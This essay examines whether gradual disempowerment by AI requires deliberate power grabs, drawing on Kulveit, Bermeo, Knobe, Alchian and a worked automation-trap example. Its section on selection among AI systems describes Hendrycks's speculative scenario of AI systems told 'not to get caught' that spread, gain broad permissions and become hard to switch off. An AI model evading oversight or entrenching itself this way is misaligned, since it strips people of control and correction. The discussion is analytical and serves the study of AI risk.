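# Do AI developers and automating firms deliberately take power in gradual disempowerment?

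## Gradual disempowerment and executive aggrandizement: the two ideas in dispute

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the roles people now fill, even if no one stages a takeover. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an older scenario of AI catastrophe, in which machines suddenly outmanoeuvre the people who built them. The paper is the conference version of an argument they first published in January 2025.

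Critics answer that such a process would have people behind it. AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, decide what to build and sell. Automating firms, the companies that use AI or other machines to replace human work or decisions, decide to buy. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults the gradual scenarios for a technological determinism that leaves out human agency and conflict. A comparable idea in political science is what Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) named executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders gradually and legally remove the limits on their own power. Both ideas describe slow losses of control in which no single step looks like a disaster, but they differ on whether anyone needs to want the result.

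### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these systems partly by open means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but the argument rests mainly on the fact that the systems cannot run without human beings. An employer who wants output needs workers who are fit, trained and willing to turn up. A government that wants revenue needs citizens with incomes to tax. Nobody designed these needs to protect anyone, but each works as a check, in the broad sense of any body, rule or dependence that can stop or correct a powerful actor. Courts, regulators, company boards and trade unions are also checks in this sense.

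*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, sensibly qualifies the premise. It acknowledges that these systems can also do people great harm, as wars and pollution show. It claims only that, on balance, they have allowed humanity to become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as paid work. An economy could then grow without most people in it, and whoever runs a company or a ministry would lose a reason to look after them. Their clearest example is taxation. A state that comes to rely mainly on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little incentive to keep those citizens represented. Elections might well continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters.

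AI could also worsen existing faults by pursuing a system's current goals more effectively than people do. Media companies already compete for attention, sometimes at their audience's expense. 80,000 Hours imagines them using AI to produce ever more addictive content, until what began as entertainment can shape political outcomes.

People would go along with this mostly because the early steps benefit them. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours sketches, a financial firm deploys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Neither loses any power at this stage, and competitors copy their success. Problems appear later, when a board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy, or when officials no longer understand the systems running a public service well enough to change them. Kulveit and colleagues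 add that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their positions to others who do not. Through this competitive selection, actors who automate grow and those who refuse shrink or disappear, whatever their intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues think that when AI erodes wages, economic pressure is likely to change government policy and public opinion rather than be checked by them. A government could pass laws to protect wages, and a public that valued human work could insist on buying it. But companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to win both over to automation, and their growing profits give them the means. Favourable policy and opinion then bring them more profit. A state with new AI tools for influencing culture could also make it harder for people to organize against any of this.

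They conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible and could end in human extinction, since human flourishing takes a lot of resources and the systems in charge would have less and less reason to spend them on people. They think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. All of this is reasoning about what incentives would be if machines outcompeted people almost everywhere, which is not yet the case. 80,000 Hours recommends work on the problem but says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

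### What the argument denies

In their summary for lay readers, Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress in AI could disempower people "without any coordinated power-seeking", the phrase that matters most for the dispute. In context, they are mainly ruling out a conspiracy among AI systems, since they are contrasting their scenario with stories in which AI systems betray humanity together. In the gradual version, the AI systems deceive nobody and follow human directions. But "any" is a broad word, and it is natural to read the phrase as also meaning that no group of executives has to plan the outcome.

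The companies involved still seek power by most ordinary standards, since the same summary describes them using their economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and gaining more economic power as a result. The scenario depends on such self-interested actors, but it requires neither coordination nor an actor whose goal is to disempower humanity. A thousand firms could each lobby against the one rule that costs them money, without ever meeting, and together leave a government unable to regulate automation. Because the argument is about what the outcome requires, it is compatible with some of these actors wanting power as much as their critics suppose.

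This kind of explanation is an agentless account, meaning that no actor needs to intend the result. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a stronger version. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) In that version, the loss occurs because institutions begin to treat human judgement as a slow and expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away", through mechanisms that "require no malice". Even if no malice is required, someone in the institution still has to approve the purchase, so an agentless account should not leave out that person's role.

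Strictly, gradual disempowerment means that humans in general lose influence. If a few people gain the influence that everyone else loses, the result is power concentration. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks concentration is much more likely as long as AI systems do what their owners want. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose out in that case, because they are few, they could coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would warn them. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical alignment problem is solved but everyone is still disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

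The figure comes from what he calls very rough notes and should carry little weight. His account of how power might become concentrated is more useful. He suggests that elites could simply let markets, competition and cultural change run their course, which would disempower everyone else without the elites explicitly seeking power. If he is right, a few people ending up with power would not show that they had set out to get it.

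### Executive aggrandizement

Bermeo, a political scientist at Oxford and Princeton, defines democratic backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of any of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. It has often been sudden. In an executive coup, for example, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once. She counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

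Executive aggrandizement is the slow process that she sees replacing them. An elected executive already in office stays there and weakens the checks on executive power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what the executive wants. The changes go through legal channels, such as a referendum, a constitutional assembly, or a legislature or court in which the leader's supporters have gained a majority. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change comes from a vote or a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate.

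One of her examples is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. His party won the 2002 election resoundingly and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. A 2004 revision of the penal code let the state prosecute journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members directly to the High Council of Judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Elected officials with a strong popular mandate made all of these changes.

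Slow democratic erosion is hard to fight because piecemeal losses may provoke only fragmented resistance. Changes to electoral laws or voter registration can seem too technical to draw people into street protests. Bermeo writes that court-packing and media restrictions are probably easier to present as dangers to democracy, but that a leader's supporters can dismiss the judges and journalists who protest as special interests. Gradual disempowerment looks similar in this respect, since in both cases the people losing influence get no obvious moment to object.

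Her article partly criticizes her fellow political scientists for focusing more on the economic and institutional correlates of democratic breakdown than on "choices and choosers". She argues that choices may be easier and quicker to influence. One could make the same criticism of an account of AI that leaves out the people making the choices.

But Bermeo also describes today's backsliding as a set of "rational responses" to local and international incentives, and she thinks the leaders who carry it out are often acting defensively. Erdoğan's policies, in her view, were a predictable reaction to recent history and to institutions that were already deeply troubled. She allows that some backsliding aims to deepen democracy. She also warns that it is often difficult to prove a nefarious purpose behind an institutional change, since established democracies alter their laws on elections and communications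 all the time. Incentives are thus an important part of Bermeo's account, as self-interested actors are of Kulveit and colleagues' account, so neither theory rests on will or circumstance alone.

### Choosers and their replacements

Applying the idea of aggrandizement to companies extends it beyond what Bermeo had in mind. She wrote about elected leaders, and her definition of backsliding covers only what states do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI-enabled authoritarian practices that can develop incrementally inside democracies and "are not exclusively enacted by state actors", since private companies also develop and deploy the systems. This is a reason to apply the idea more widely, but a company has no electorate and cannot claim a mandate from one. Calling an AI developer or an automating firm an aggrandizer therefore leaves out the elections and keeps the core of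 the idea, an actor who deliberately enlarges its own power by weakening what could restrain it.

Even the core fits some corporate acts better than others. A company that pays lobbyists to defeat a law regulating its products aims to weaken a check. A company that replaces half its call-centre staff with software also weakens a check, because the remaining workers have less bargaining power, but it may only want to lower its costs. If its managers expect this loss of bargaining power but do not aim at it, the loss is a foreseen side effect. Packing a court looks more like the lobbying. Most of the steps in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe look more like the call-centre case, although the scenario also includes lobbying.

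It also matters whether someone else in the same job would have acted differently. Suppose a manager refuses to automate, her firm loses customers to a cheaper rival, and the shareholders replace her with someone who will automate. Her choice was real, but it only delayed automation. When each firm gains by automating but all are worse off once every firm has done it, they are in a collective-action trap, and replacing their leaders will not get them out. Joint restraint might, meaning a rule, pause or agreement that binds all rivals at once, so that none loses ground by complying. But if a particular executive could have held back without losing much and went ahead anyway, that person's decision helps explain the outcome, and a stronger board or regulator might have changed it.

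Someone approves each decision to remove people from an economy or a ministry, so gradual disempowerment involves human choice in at least a minimal sense. Do the people making these choices also dismantle the checks on themselves, as in Bermeo's account of executive aggrandizement? If so, how much does that matter when anyone else in their position would have chosen the same?

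## The objection that someone is choosing, and what it must show

Critics who say that people are choosing this future disagree about which people matter. Jedlička focuses mostly on those who might resist. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. He expects more because workers have resisted before. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He concedes that the early revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

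He brings companies into his argument with an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Those who want to go through may also hire others to open it. People therefore choose at least twice, when they create a technology and when they adopt it. This is a fair reply to anyone who describes automation as something that happens without human choice, but it does not establish why people choose it. A company may adopt AI because it wants more control, or because a competitor already has.

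The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, accuses them more directly. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that the path the industry offers is only one of several. It says that around 2012 it became clear that more data and computing power could substantially improve AI models, even with existing algorithms. It adds that the technology giants, which controlled a disproportionate share of both, quickly moved to hire the people who knew how to use them. The institute also describes cloud companies that automatically upgraded business customers to new AI features and raised the price, employers who pressed software engineers to use coding tools that undermined their profession, and an industry that uses talk of AGI and of a race with China to avoid scrutiny.

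The institute considers it no coincidence that a "bigger-is-better" approach to AI suits the companies with the most computers. Those companies probably did welcome the approach for that reason. But bigger models also performed better, which would have been reason enough to build them, so the benefit to the companies is weak evidence of a plan. The automatic upgrades are better evidence of choice, because a cloud company could have let its customers choose whether to adopt the new features.

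In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that better technology does not reliably make most people better off. *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely* (Dizikes, 2023) summarizes one of their cases, medieval England, where farming and building techniques improved and cathedrals went up, but elites captured virtually all the gains, and peasants had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300. Early in the Industrial Revolution, too, many people made fortunes while workers' real incomes stagnated or fell. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Acemoglu says that sharing those gains took a complete change in British institutions, and that the elites and upper middle classes resisted this change.

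Acemoglu and Johnson also think that powerful people influence which technologies exist. In an excerpt published by MIT Sloan, they call this the most pernicious effect of corporate power today, because it is moving technology too far towards automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. A hospital software company, for example, could spend its budget on a tool that helps nurses make harder decisions or on one that lets the hospital employ fewer nurses. If most of the money goes to the second kind, hospitals will later compete by automating, but only because someone else decided which tools they could buy.

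This objection challenges an agentless account more seriously than a list of corporate misdeeds does, because it suggests that somebody chose the options that competition selects from. The history supports part of it well, showing that elites kept the gains from new technology and resisted reform. It is less clear that they chose particular machines to keep other people weak, since a landowner could build a windmill for the income and still end up with more power over his tenants.

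### Accounts that need no bad actors

Even if all of this is true, greed may not explain much. Every society has greedy people, but they get much further in some than in others. It may therefore be more useful to ask why a grab for power succeeds, and to look for the answer in the system's design: whether newcomers can enter a market, whether rivals can make agreements that hold, and whether those who lose one round can compete in the next.

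But systems have designers too. If a market stays closed because the dominant company lobbied against opening it, then the system's design is partly that company's doing. Explaining an outcome by system design works best for pressures that no participant created and none could remove alone.

*Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), by the writer, programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, argues that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy even if it worked as intended and nobody involved was malign. It would only need to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital. Butterick compares this to a river carving the Grand Canyon without intending to. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects people to lose political importance along with their economic importance, and he adds that many would come to depend on AI companies for basic goods. He is hardly a defender of those companies,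 since he is co-counsel for plaintiffs suing several of them.

His most concrete example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was very productive but too expensive for most growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and roughly 32,000 jobs were lost as a result. This could happen without anyone wanting to drive out the small growers.

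The comparison with a river is limited, though, because people decide whether to pursue a technology at all and how to design it, two early decisions that Winner himself stresses. Butterick's essay also describes many deliberate actors, including executives who sell AI as a replacement for workers and one who took a powerful post in government. He gives good reasons to think that democracy could decay without bad intentions, which does not mean that no one has them.

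### A test for aggrandizers

A company that merely approves a purchase of AI does not resemble the leaders Bermeo described. One that sets out to free itself from control does. Adapting her idea to companies gives five conditions for calling one an aggrandizer:

1. It is an identifiable agent, such as a particular company or executive.
2. It gains discretionary power, meaning that it can afterwards do more without anyone else's agreement.
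3. It weakens a check.
4. It does so on purpose, either as a goal or as a means to one.
5. It had a real alternative, meaning that it could have held back without being ruined or replaced.

It is sometimes easy to identify who is choosing. Butterick mentions a technology executive who laid off 40% of his employees in early 2026 and attributed the decision to AI. Butterick also expects AI to shrink the number of large law firms to a handful, and there it is harder to say who chose. Partners at dozens of firms would each have contributed by buying software or agreeing to a merger, but none would have decided how many firms there should be.

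A company can profit from automation without gaining discretionary power. Butterick points out that a company which replaces its expert staff with a vendor's AI has made its own work easy to copy, because competitors can buy the same AI. It saves money at first, but may then face falling prices and become dependent on its supplier. By contrast, the cloud companies in the AI Now Institute's account can change their product and prices with little fear of objection if leaving would cost their customers too much. Automation may therefore give more power to the companies that sell AI than to many of those that buy it.

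Competition is a check on companies because customers can leave one that treats them badly. The AI Now Institute cites the antitrust case in which the US government proved that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Such conduct weakens that check. A company that wins customers with a better product also grows, but its rivals can still win them back.

Purpose is much harder to establish, and political scientists have the same difficulty with presidents. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, infers it from a pattern of conduct. She separates a leader's accountability to other parts of the state, such as courts and the legislature, from accountability to voters and the opposition. A leader who weakens one of these may be experimenting within democratic bounds, but she argues that a leader who attacks both at roughly the same time probably wants to undermine the democratic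 system itself. To find such leaders, she uses expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project and looks for a significant decline within five years in at least one of five measures of accountability to other parts of the state and at least one of seven measures of accountability to voters and the opposition. After checking the results against other sources, she counts 26 cases between 1989 and 2019.

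One could look for a similar pattern in companies. A company that fought its regulator while making it harder for customers to leave and for staff to organize would look more purposeful than a company that did only one of these. The pattern would be weaker evidence of purpose than it is for presidents, because a company can easily have a separate commercial reason for each step. Laebens also counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. Most of her 26 leaders were eventually forced out, and only a minority brought down their democracies. By the same reasoning, a company that spends heavily to defeat a safety law shows what it wanted even if it loses.

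The critics are weakest on whether companies have a real alternative. The AI Now Institute and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a society could have developed different technology, and they are very likely right. But an option open to a society may not be open to any one company. When the executive in Butterick's example cut 40% of his staff, the share price rose by nearly 25%. Investors evidently liked the decision, but we can't infer from that what would have happened to him or the company if he had kept everyone on. We would need to look at similar companies that did not cut their staff.

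Winner observed that people's original flexibility in choosing a technology largely disappears once they have committed money, equipment and habits to it. An AI developer deciding what to build next may therefore have more real alternatives than a call-centre operator deciding, ten years later, whether to buy what all its competitors already use.

### Whether a company can intend anything

The test assumes that a company can have purposes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that represents the world, forms goals, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. They argue that some organizations meet this standard, and that an organization's attitudes are not simply those of most of its members.

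Their argument starts from a problem with majority voting. Suppose three directors agree that the company should replace its support staff with AI if the system is reliable and would save money, but not otherwise. They vote as follows.

| | Is it reliable? | Would it save money? | Should we replace the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
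| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, yet a majority of the board accepts each of the two reasons for replacing the staff and a majority rejects the conclusion. A board that wants to act coherently needs a rule for resolving this. It might vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, in which case the company will replace its staff even though two of the three directors think it should not.

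A company can therefore intend, in a fairly literal sense, something that most of the people running it do not favour. The best evidence of its intentions is the decisions its procedures produce, such as board resolutions, budgets and bonus targets. A chief executive's boast at a conference is weaker evidence, unless the company then acts on it. An industry usually has no such procedures, so "the AI industry wants less regulation" is shorthand for what a number of companies want, except where they have set up a trade association to pursue it for them.

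### The chairman who does not care

Does a company that weakens a check only as a foreseen side effect of seeking profit do so on purpose?

The philosopher Joshua Knobe put a very similar question to the public in an experiment reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a company's vice-president proposes to the chairman a new programme that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In the second version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is equally indifferent.

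Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people, in which a lieutenant cares only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful versions and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

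Knobe's samples were small, but the result has held up. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, list later studies that found the same asymmetry with other stories, in several languages and in different populations. Researchers disagree mainly about what it means. Some suspect that people call the harm intentional only because they do not want to seem to excuse the chairman. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood appeared to confirm this. Many of their participants agreed with a statement that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and deserved blame, but did not harm it intentionally.

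Sytsma and colleagues thought that participants might have agreed that the chairman was to blame and overlooked the denial that he acted intentionally. They asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intention and blame. About 52% ranked the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame first, compared with 21% for the one Lindauer and Southwood had used. In a further study with 250 people, giving participants other ways to express blame did not significantly change how they rated the statements. So most people who call the harm intentional probably mean it.

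They might mean it for reasons other than moral disapproval. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, suggests that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think such costs are incurred intentionally. Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, argues that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but that a person follows a norm intentionally only if they are guided by it.

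On any of these readings, the chairman does not aim to harm the environment; in the story, he explicitly does not care about it. If 82% of people still call the harm intentional, the same verdict on a real executive cannot show that he aimed to cause harm. Public anger at AI companies may be justified, and it may be right to hold them responsible for harm they knowingly caused. But critics need other evidence to show that the companies wanted to escape control.

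A better sign that someone aims at an effect is what they would do if it failed to appear. The chairman would be just as happy with a programme that made the same profit without affecting the environment. An executive who bought software partly to gain control over the workforce would be disappointed if the union stayed as strong as before, and would probably try something else. By the same reasoning, someone can aim at power without wanting it for its own sake. A company that lobbies against a safety law may care only about profit, but its plan depends on defeating the law.

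A side effect can also become an aim. Suppose a company automates half its call centre to save money, then notices that the remaining staff have stopped asking for raises. If it later lobbies against a law that would restore their bargaining power, it is deliberately keeping them weak, even though it did not set out to weaken them. How a company responds to attempts to repair the damage may therefore reveal more about its purposes than its original decision.

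### Companies without a mandate

Even when a company meets all five conditions, the comparison with elected leaders has limits, because a company has no electorate. It may point to its millions of customers instead, but someone who pays for a chatbot has not agreed that its maker should have more influence over the law.

Companies also face different checks from presidents. A president with a loyal majority can rewrite the laws that bind him, whereas a company has to persuade someone in government to do it. But a company can buy a competitor or replace its workers without asking voters, and it can lose its power by going bankrupt. Beating an opponent also means something different for a company, because markets are supposed to encourage companies to take rivals' customers. Doing so counts as aggrandizement only if it also makes it harder for anyone to compete in future.

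Political scientists already recognize aggrandizers other than presidents and prime ministers. Laebens notes that legislative and judicial elites can sometimes be responsible. Gamboa and Schwartz (2026) examine several such cases in *New Forms of Democratic Erosion in Latin America*. In Peru, Congress led the attack on democratic institutions while the presidency was weak. In Guatemala, judges and prosecutors did so, backed by a wider coalition that included business elites and criminal groups.

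Gamboa and Schwartz count economic elites among the actors who may take part in democratic erosion, but they hold that it ultimately comes from within the state. On their view, a company that helped officials disable a court would be an accomplice, while one that weakened a union or bought up its rivals would fall outside their subject, however powerful it became.

Their work is still useful for thinking about what such a company might want. In Guatemala the coalition was mainly protecting corruption and its members' impunity, and had no single leader whose power it was trying to increase. Similarly, a company that lobbies only to avoid inspections might not want to govern anyone. But if it succeeds, it gains discretionary power to the extent that it can do things an inspector would have stopped.

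## How competition could remove human influence without anyone intending it

Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". If they are right, few automating firms could meet the last condition for being an aggrandizer, which is that the company could have held back without being ruined or replaced. A manager's motives would then have little effect on whether her company automated.

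"Displaced" could mean that a company closes, that it survives with fewer customers, or that its owners replace the person in charge. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the displacement of companies in the most detail. They expect AI to do routine work more cheaply and to make better, faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so a company that insisted on strict human oversight might become uncompetitive. They also give reasons why the gap could widen. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas every human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay social security contributions and minimum wages for human workers but face few such costs for AI. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over some kind of work, they also have less reason to invest in human skill at it, which makes AI look even better by comparison.

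### Survival without foresight

The idea that competition can transform an industry without anyone planning it is much older than AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian asked how economists could predict what firms would do when managers cannot foresee the results of their own decisions. He answered that competition selects firms largely by their results. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasoning.

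He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, even though the travellers knew nothing. If the stations move to another road, different travellers will keep going, although nobody has changed route.

In another of his examples, which is closer to automation, wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so they are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour than the average firm did before, even though no firm has replaced a worker. A fall in the price of AI could have the same effect.

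Alchian did not think firms really behave so blindly. He started from this extreme case to show that the result does not require foresight or motivation, and then added them back. His argument, like Butterick's comparison with a river, does not show whether anyone also intended the result.

He also argued that a firm can survive without making the largest profit possible. It only has to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors. If every firm in an industry keeps more staff than it needs, none of them has to fail because of it.

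Alchian was also wary of inferring skill from success. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. With enough players, luck alone produces a few very long winning runs. Critics who infer from the size of today's largest AI companies that somebody planned their dominance should ask how many others had the same ambitions and failed.

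### Elimination, avoidance and imitation

In Alchian's wage example, firms that use a lot of labour go out of business. But people also say that competition made a company automate when the company is still in business, and they may mean either of two different things by it.

Suppose several insurers employ people to assess claims. One insurer keeps all its assessors, loses customers to cheaper rivals and closes. This elimination lowers the human share of the industry's work even though the failed insurer never automated anything. The managers of a second insurer see what happened and replace half their assessors to avoid elimination. A third insurer is in no danger, but its managers read that a successful competitor has replaced its assessors, and they copy it.

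Alchian thought imitation was very common, because managers usually cannot tell which of a successful firm's habits made it successful. Copying also spares them a decision they might be blamed for, since people more readily excuse a failure as bad luck when the choice was conventional. Automation could therefore spread through an industry even if it is unprofitable there.

These cases differ in how far competition excuses the managers. The second insurer's managers made a choice, but their company would have failed otherwise. The third insurer's managers had a good alternative, and competition does not excuse them if they also wanted to get rid of a troublesome union.

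When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would decide within a year that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). If they do, some may be copying Block while others may fear competition from companies like it, and a count of layoffs will not distinguish these motives. Economists can try to measure how often firms automate under threat of failure by using records of which firms grow and which close.

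### Splitting the change in two

The Price equation, from evolutionary theory, separates the effect of some firms outgrowing others from the effect of firms changing internally. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites it as evidence that natural selection is not confined to living things, since the equation contains nothing about genes or biology. Applied to an industry, it reads:

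change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the share of a firm's work that humans do, and Δz is the change in that share over a period. The firm's growth factor, w, is its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start, and w̄ is the average of w across firms. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth factor and human share, which is negative when firms where humans do a larger share of the work tend to grow less. E(wΔz) is the average across firms of w times Δz.

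In one example, two firms start at the same size. Humans do 0.8 of the work in the first and 0.2 in the second, so the mean human share is 0.5. The first firm then shrinks by a tenth (w = 0.9) and the second grows by a tenth (w = 1.1), so the average growth factor, w̄, is 1. During the same period, the first firm cuts its human share from 0.8 to 0.7.

- **Selection between the firms:** the average of w times z is (0.72 + 0.22)/2 = 0.47. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 × 0.5, gives −0.03.
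- **Change inside the firms:** only one firm changed, so the term is (0.9 × −0.1 + 1.1 × 0)/2 = −0.045.

The mean human share falls by 0.075, to 0.425. The final sizes give the same mean, because the human-heavy firm now makes up 45% of the industry with a human share of 0.7, and the automated firm makes up 55% with a human share of 0.2.

Competition may have caused more than 40% of the fall, because the human-heavy firm was shrinking and its managers may have made the cut from 0.8 to 0.7 to keep it from failing. If its bank had threatened to call in a loan after one more period like this, competition caused the cut as much as it caused the loss of customers. If the managers had merely copied the other firm, or wanted a weaker workforce, the figures would be the same. Change inside firms includes both cuts made to avoid failure and cuts made in imitation, and telling them apart takes evidence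 about what would have happened to the firm without the cut.

The selection term also doesn't establish that staffing affected growth, since the human-heavy firm may have shrunk because its product was worse. And in this form the equation covers only firms that existed at the start, so a new company with hardly any employees would lower the industry's average without appearing in either term.

Selection could eventually cause most of the decline in human share. If neither firm ever changed its human share and the gap in growth persisted, the mean would fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 after five periods and 0.27 after ten. That decline is slow enough for a government to notice. Avoidance and imitation speed it up, and both require someone to make a decision.

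People might do little of the work in an industry and still own or regulate it, so a falling human share of work doesn't necessarily mean a loss of influence. The selection argument requires a further premise, which Kulveit and colleagues defend, that much of people's influence depends on others needing their work.

### Rival states

Technological determinism is more defensible when it is based on competition than in the form Jedlička attacks, because it doesn't require believing that machines develop by themselves or that people cannot refuse them. People often refuse or reshape technology within a single factory or town, but those who refuse a useful machine may lose customers or territory to rivals who accept it. Strikers who keep a machine out of their factory win a real victory, but it lasts only as long as the factory keeps its customers.

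The same reasoning applies to countries. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by other states. They think the structure of the international system affects how intensely states compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to enact policies that speed up adoption.

States disappear far less often than companies do, so their efforts to avoid losing probably matter more here than the elimination of those that lose. Leaders' choices therefore play a larger part. A defence minister may hand decisions to AI because she fears that an enemy's forces will react faster than hers, without wanting any more power over her own citizens. If pressure between states varies as Milner and Solstad suggest, the same minister might have refused in a decade when that pressure was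 weaker.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI systems themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. He expects AI to meet all three because companies will give their systems different goals and restrictions, developers will build new systems from old ones, and customers will prefer some systems to others.

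In his illustrative story, a company's AI has spent a year writing advertisements from detailed instructions. The managers find that they save time by just asking for a new campaign. Reviewers who have had nothing to correct for months stop checking. The AI needs more permissions for these broader tasks, so the company gives it access to bank accounts and eventually the power to hire and fire. No one tries to take power from anyone else, and companies that refuse to give AI this much control lose out to competitors that allow it.

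Some companies tell their AI systems never to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. Systems told not to get caught have more options and will do better on average, so they spread. People are also quicker to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one that has become part of daily operations, so the systems still running after some years will tend to be hard to remove.

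Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, but he means only that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well, because humans then have less control.

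The effect of competition depends largely on who selects the AI systems. At least in the early stages, people decide which systems to buy and copy, just as they decided which dogs to breed. If customers could recognize a law-abiding system and cared enough to pay for one, competition would favour it. Hendrycks replies that developers have some economic incentive to make AI safer, but that the desire for performance has outweighed it. As evidence, he cites developers' move away from programs like IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect, to neural networks that worked better but that nobody fully understood.

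That history shows developers accepting less transparency in exchange for performance, but not that customers would accept a system that deceives them. Hendrycks's better argument is that an AI can spread by appearing useful, since customers can select only on what they can see. He describes his story as speculative and far from certain, and it is best read as an account of what could happen if buyers cannot tell good systems from bad ones.

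If it did happen, even the executives who won the competition would lose control, which is the reverse of what an aggrandizer wants. (Davidson, for one, doubts that a few well-advised leaders would let it get that far.)

### The automation trap

So far, the firms that automate have gained at the expense of those that do not, but they could all lose. Workers are also customers, so a company that lays people off removes some spending from the economy, and most of that spending would have gone to other companies.

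Suppose an industry has ten firms. Automating saves a firm 3 units of money but reduces total demand for the industry's products by 8 units, a loss that all ten firms share equally. Each automation therefore costs every firm 0.8, including the one that automates. The table shows a firm's gain or loss compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

| Other firms that automate | This firm keeps its workers | This firm automates |
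|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2.2 |
| Four | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| All nine | −7.2 | −5.0 |

In every row, the firm is 2.2 better off if it automates. So all ten firms automate, and each ends up 5 worse off than if none had. Warning the executives would not help, because each could agree and still be better off automating.

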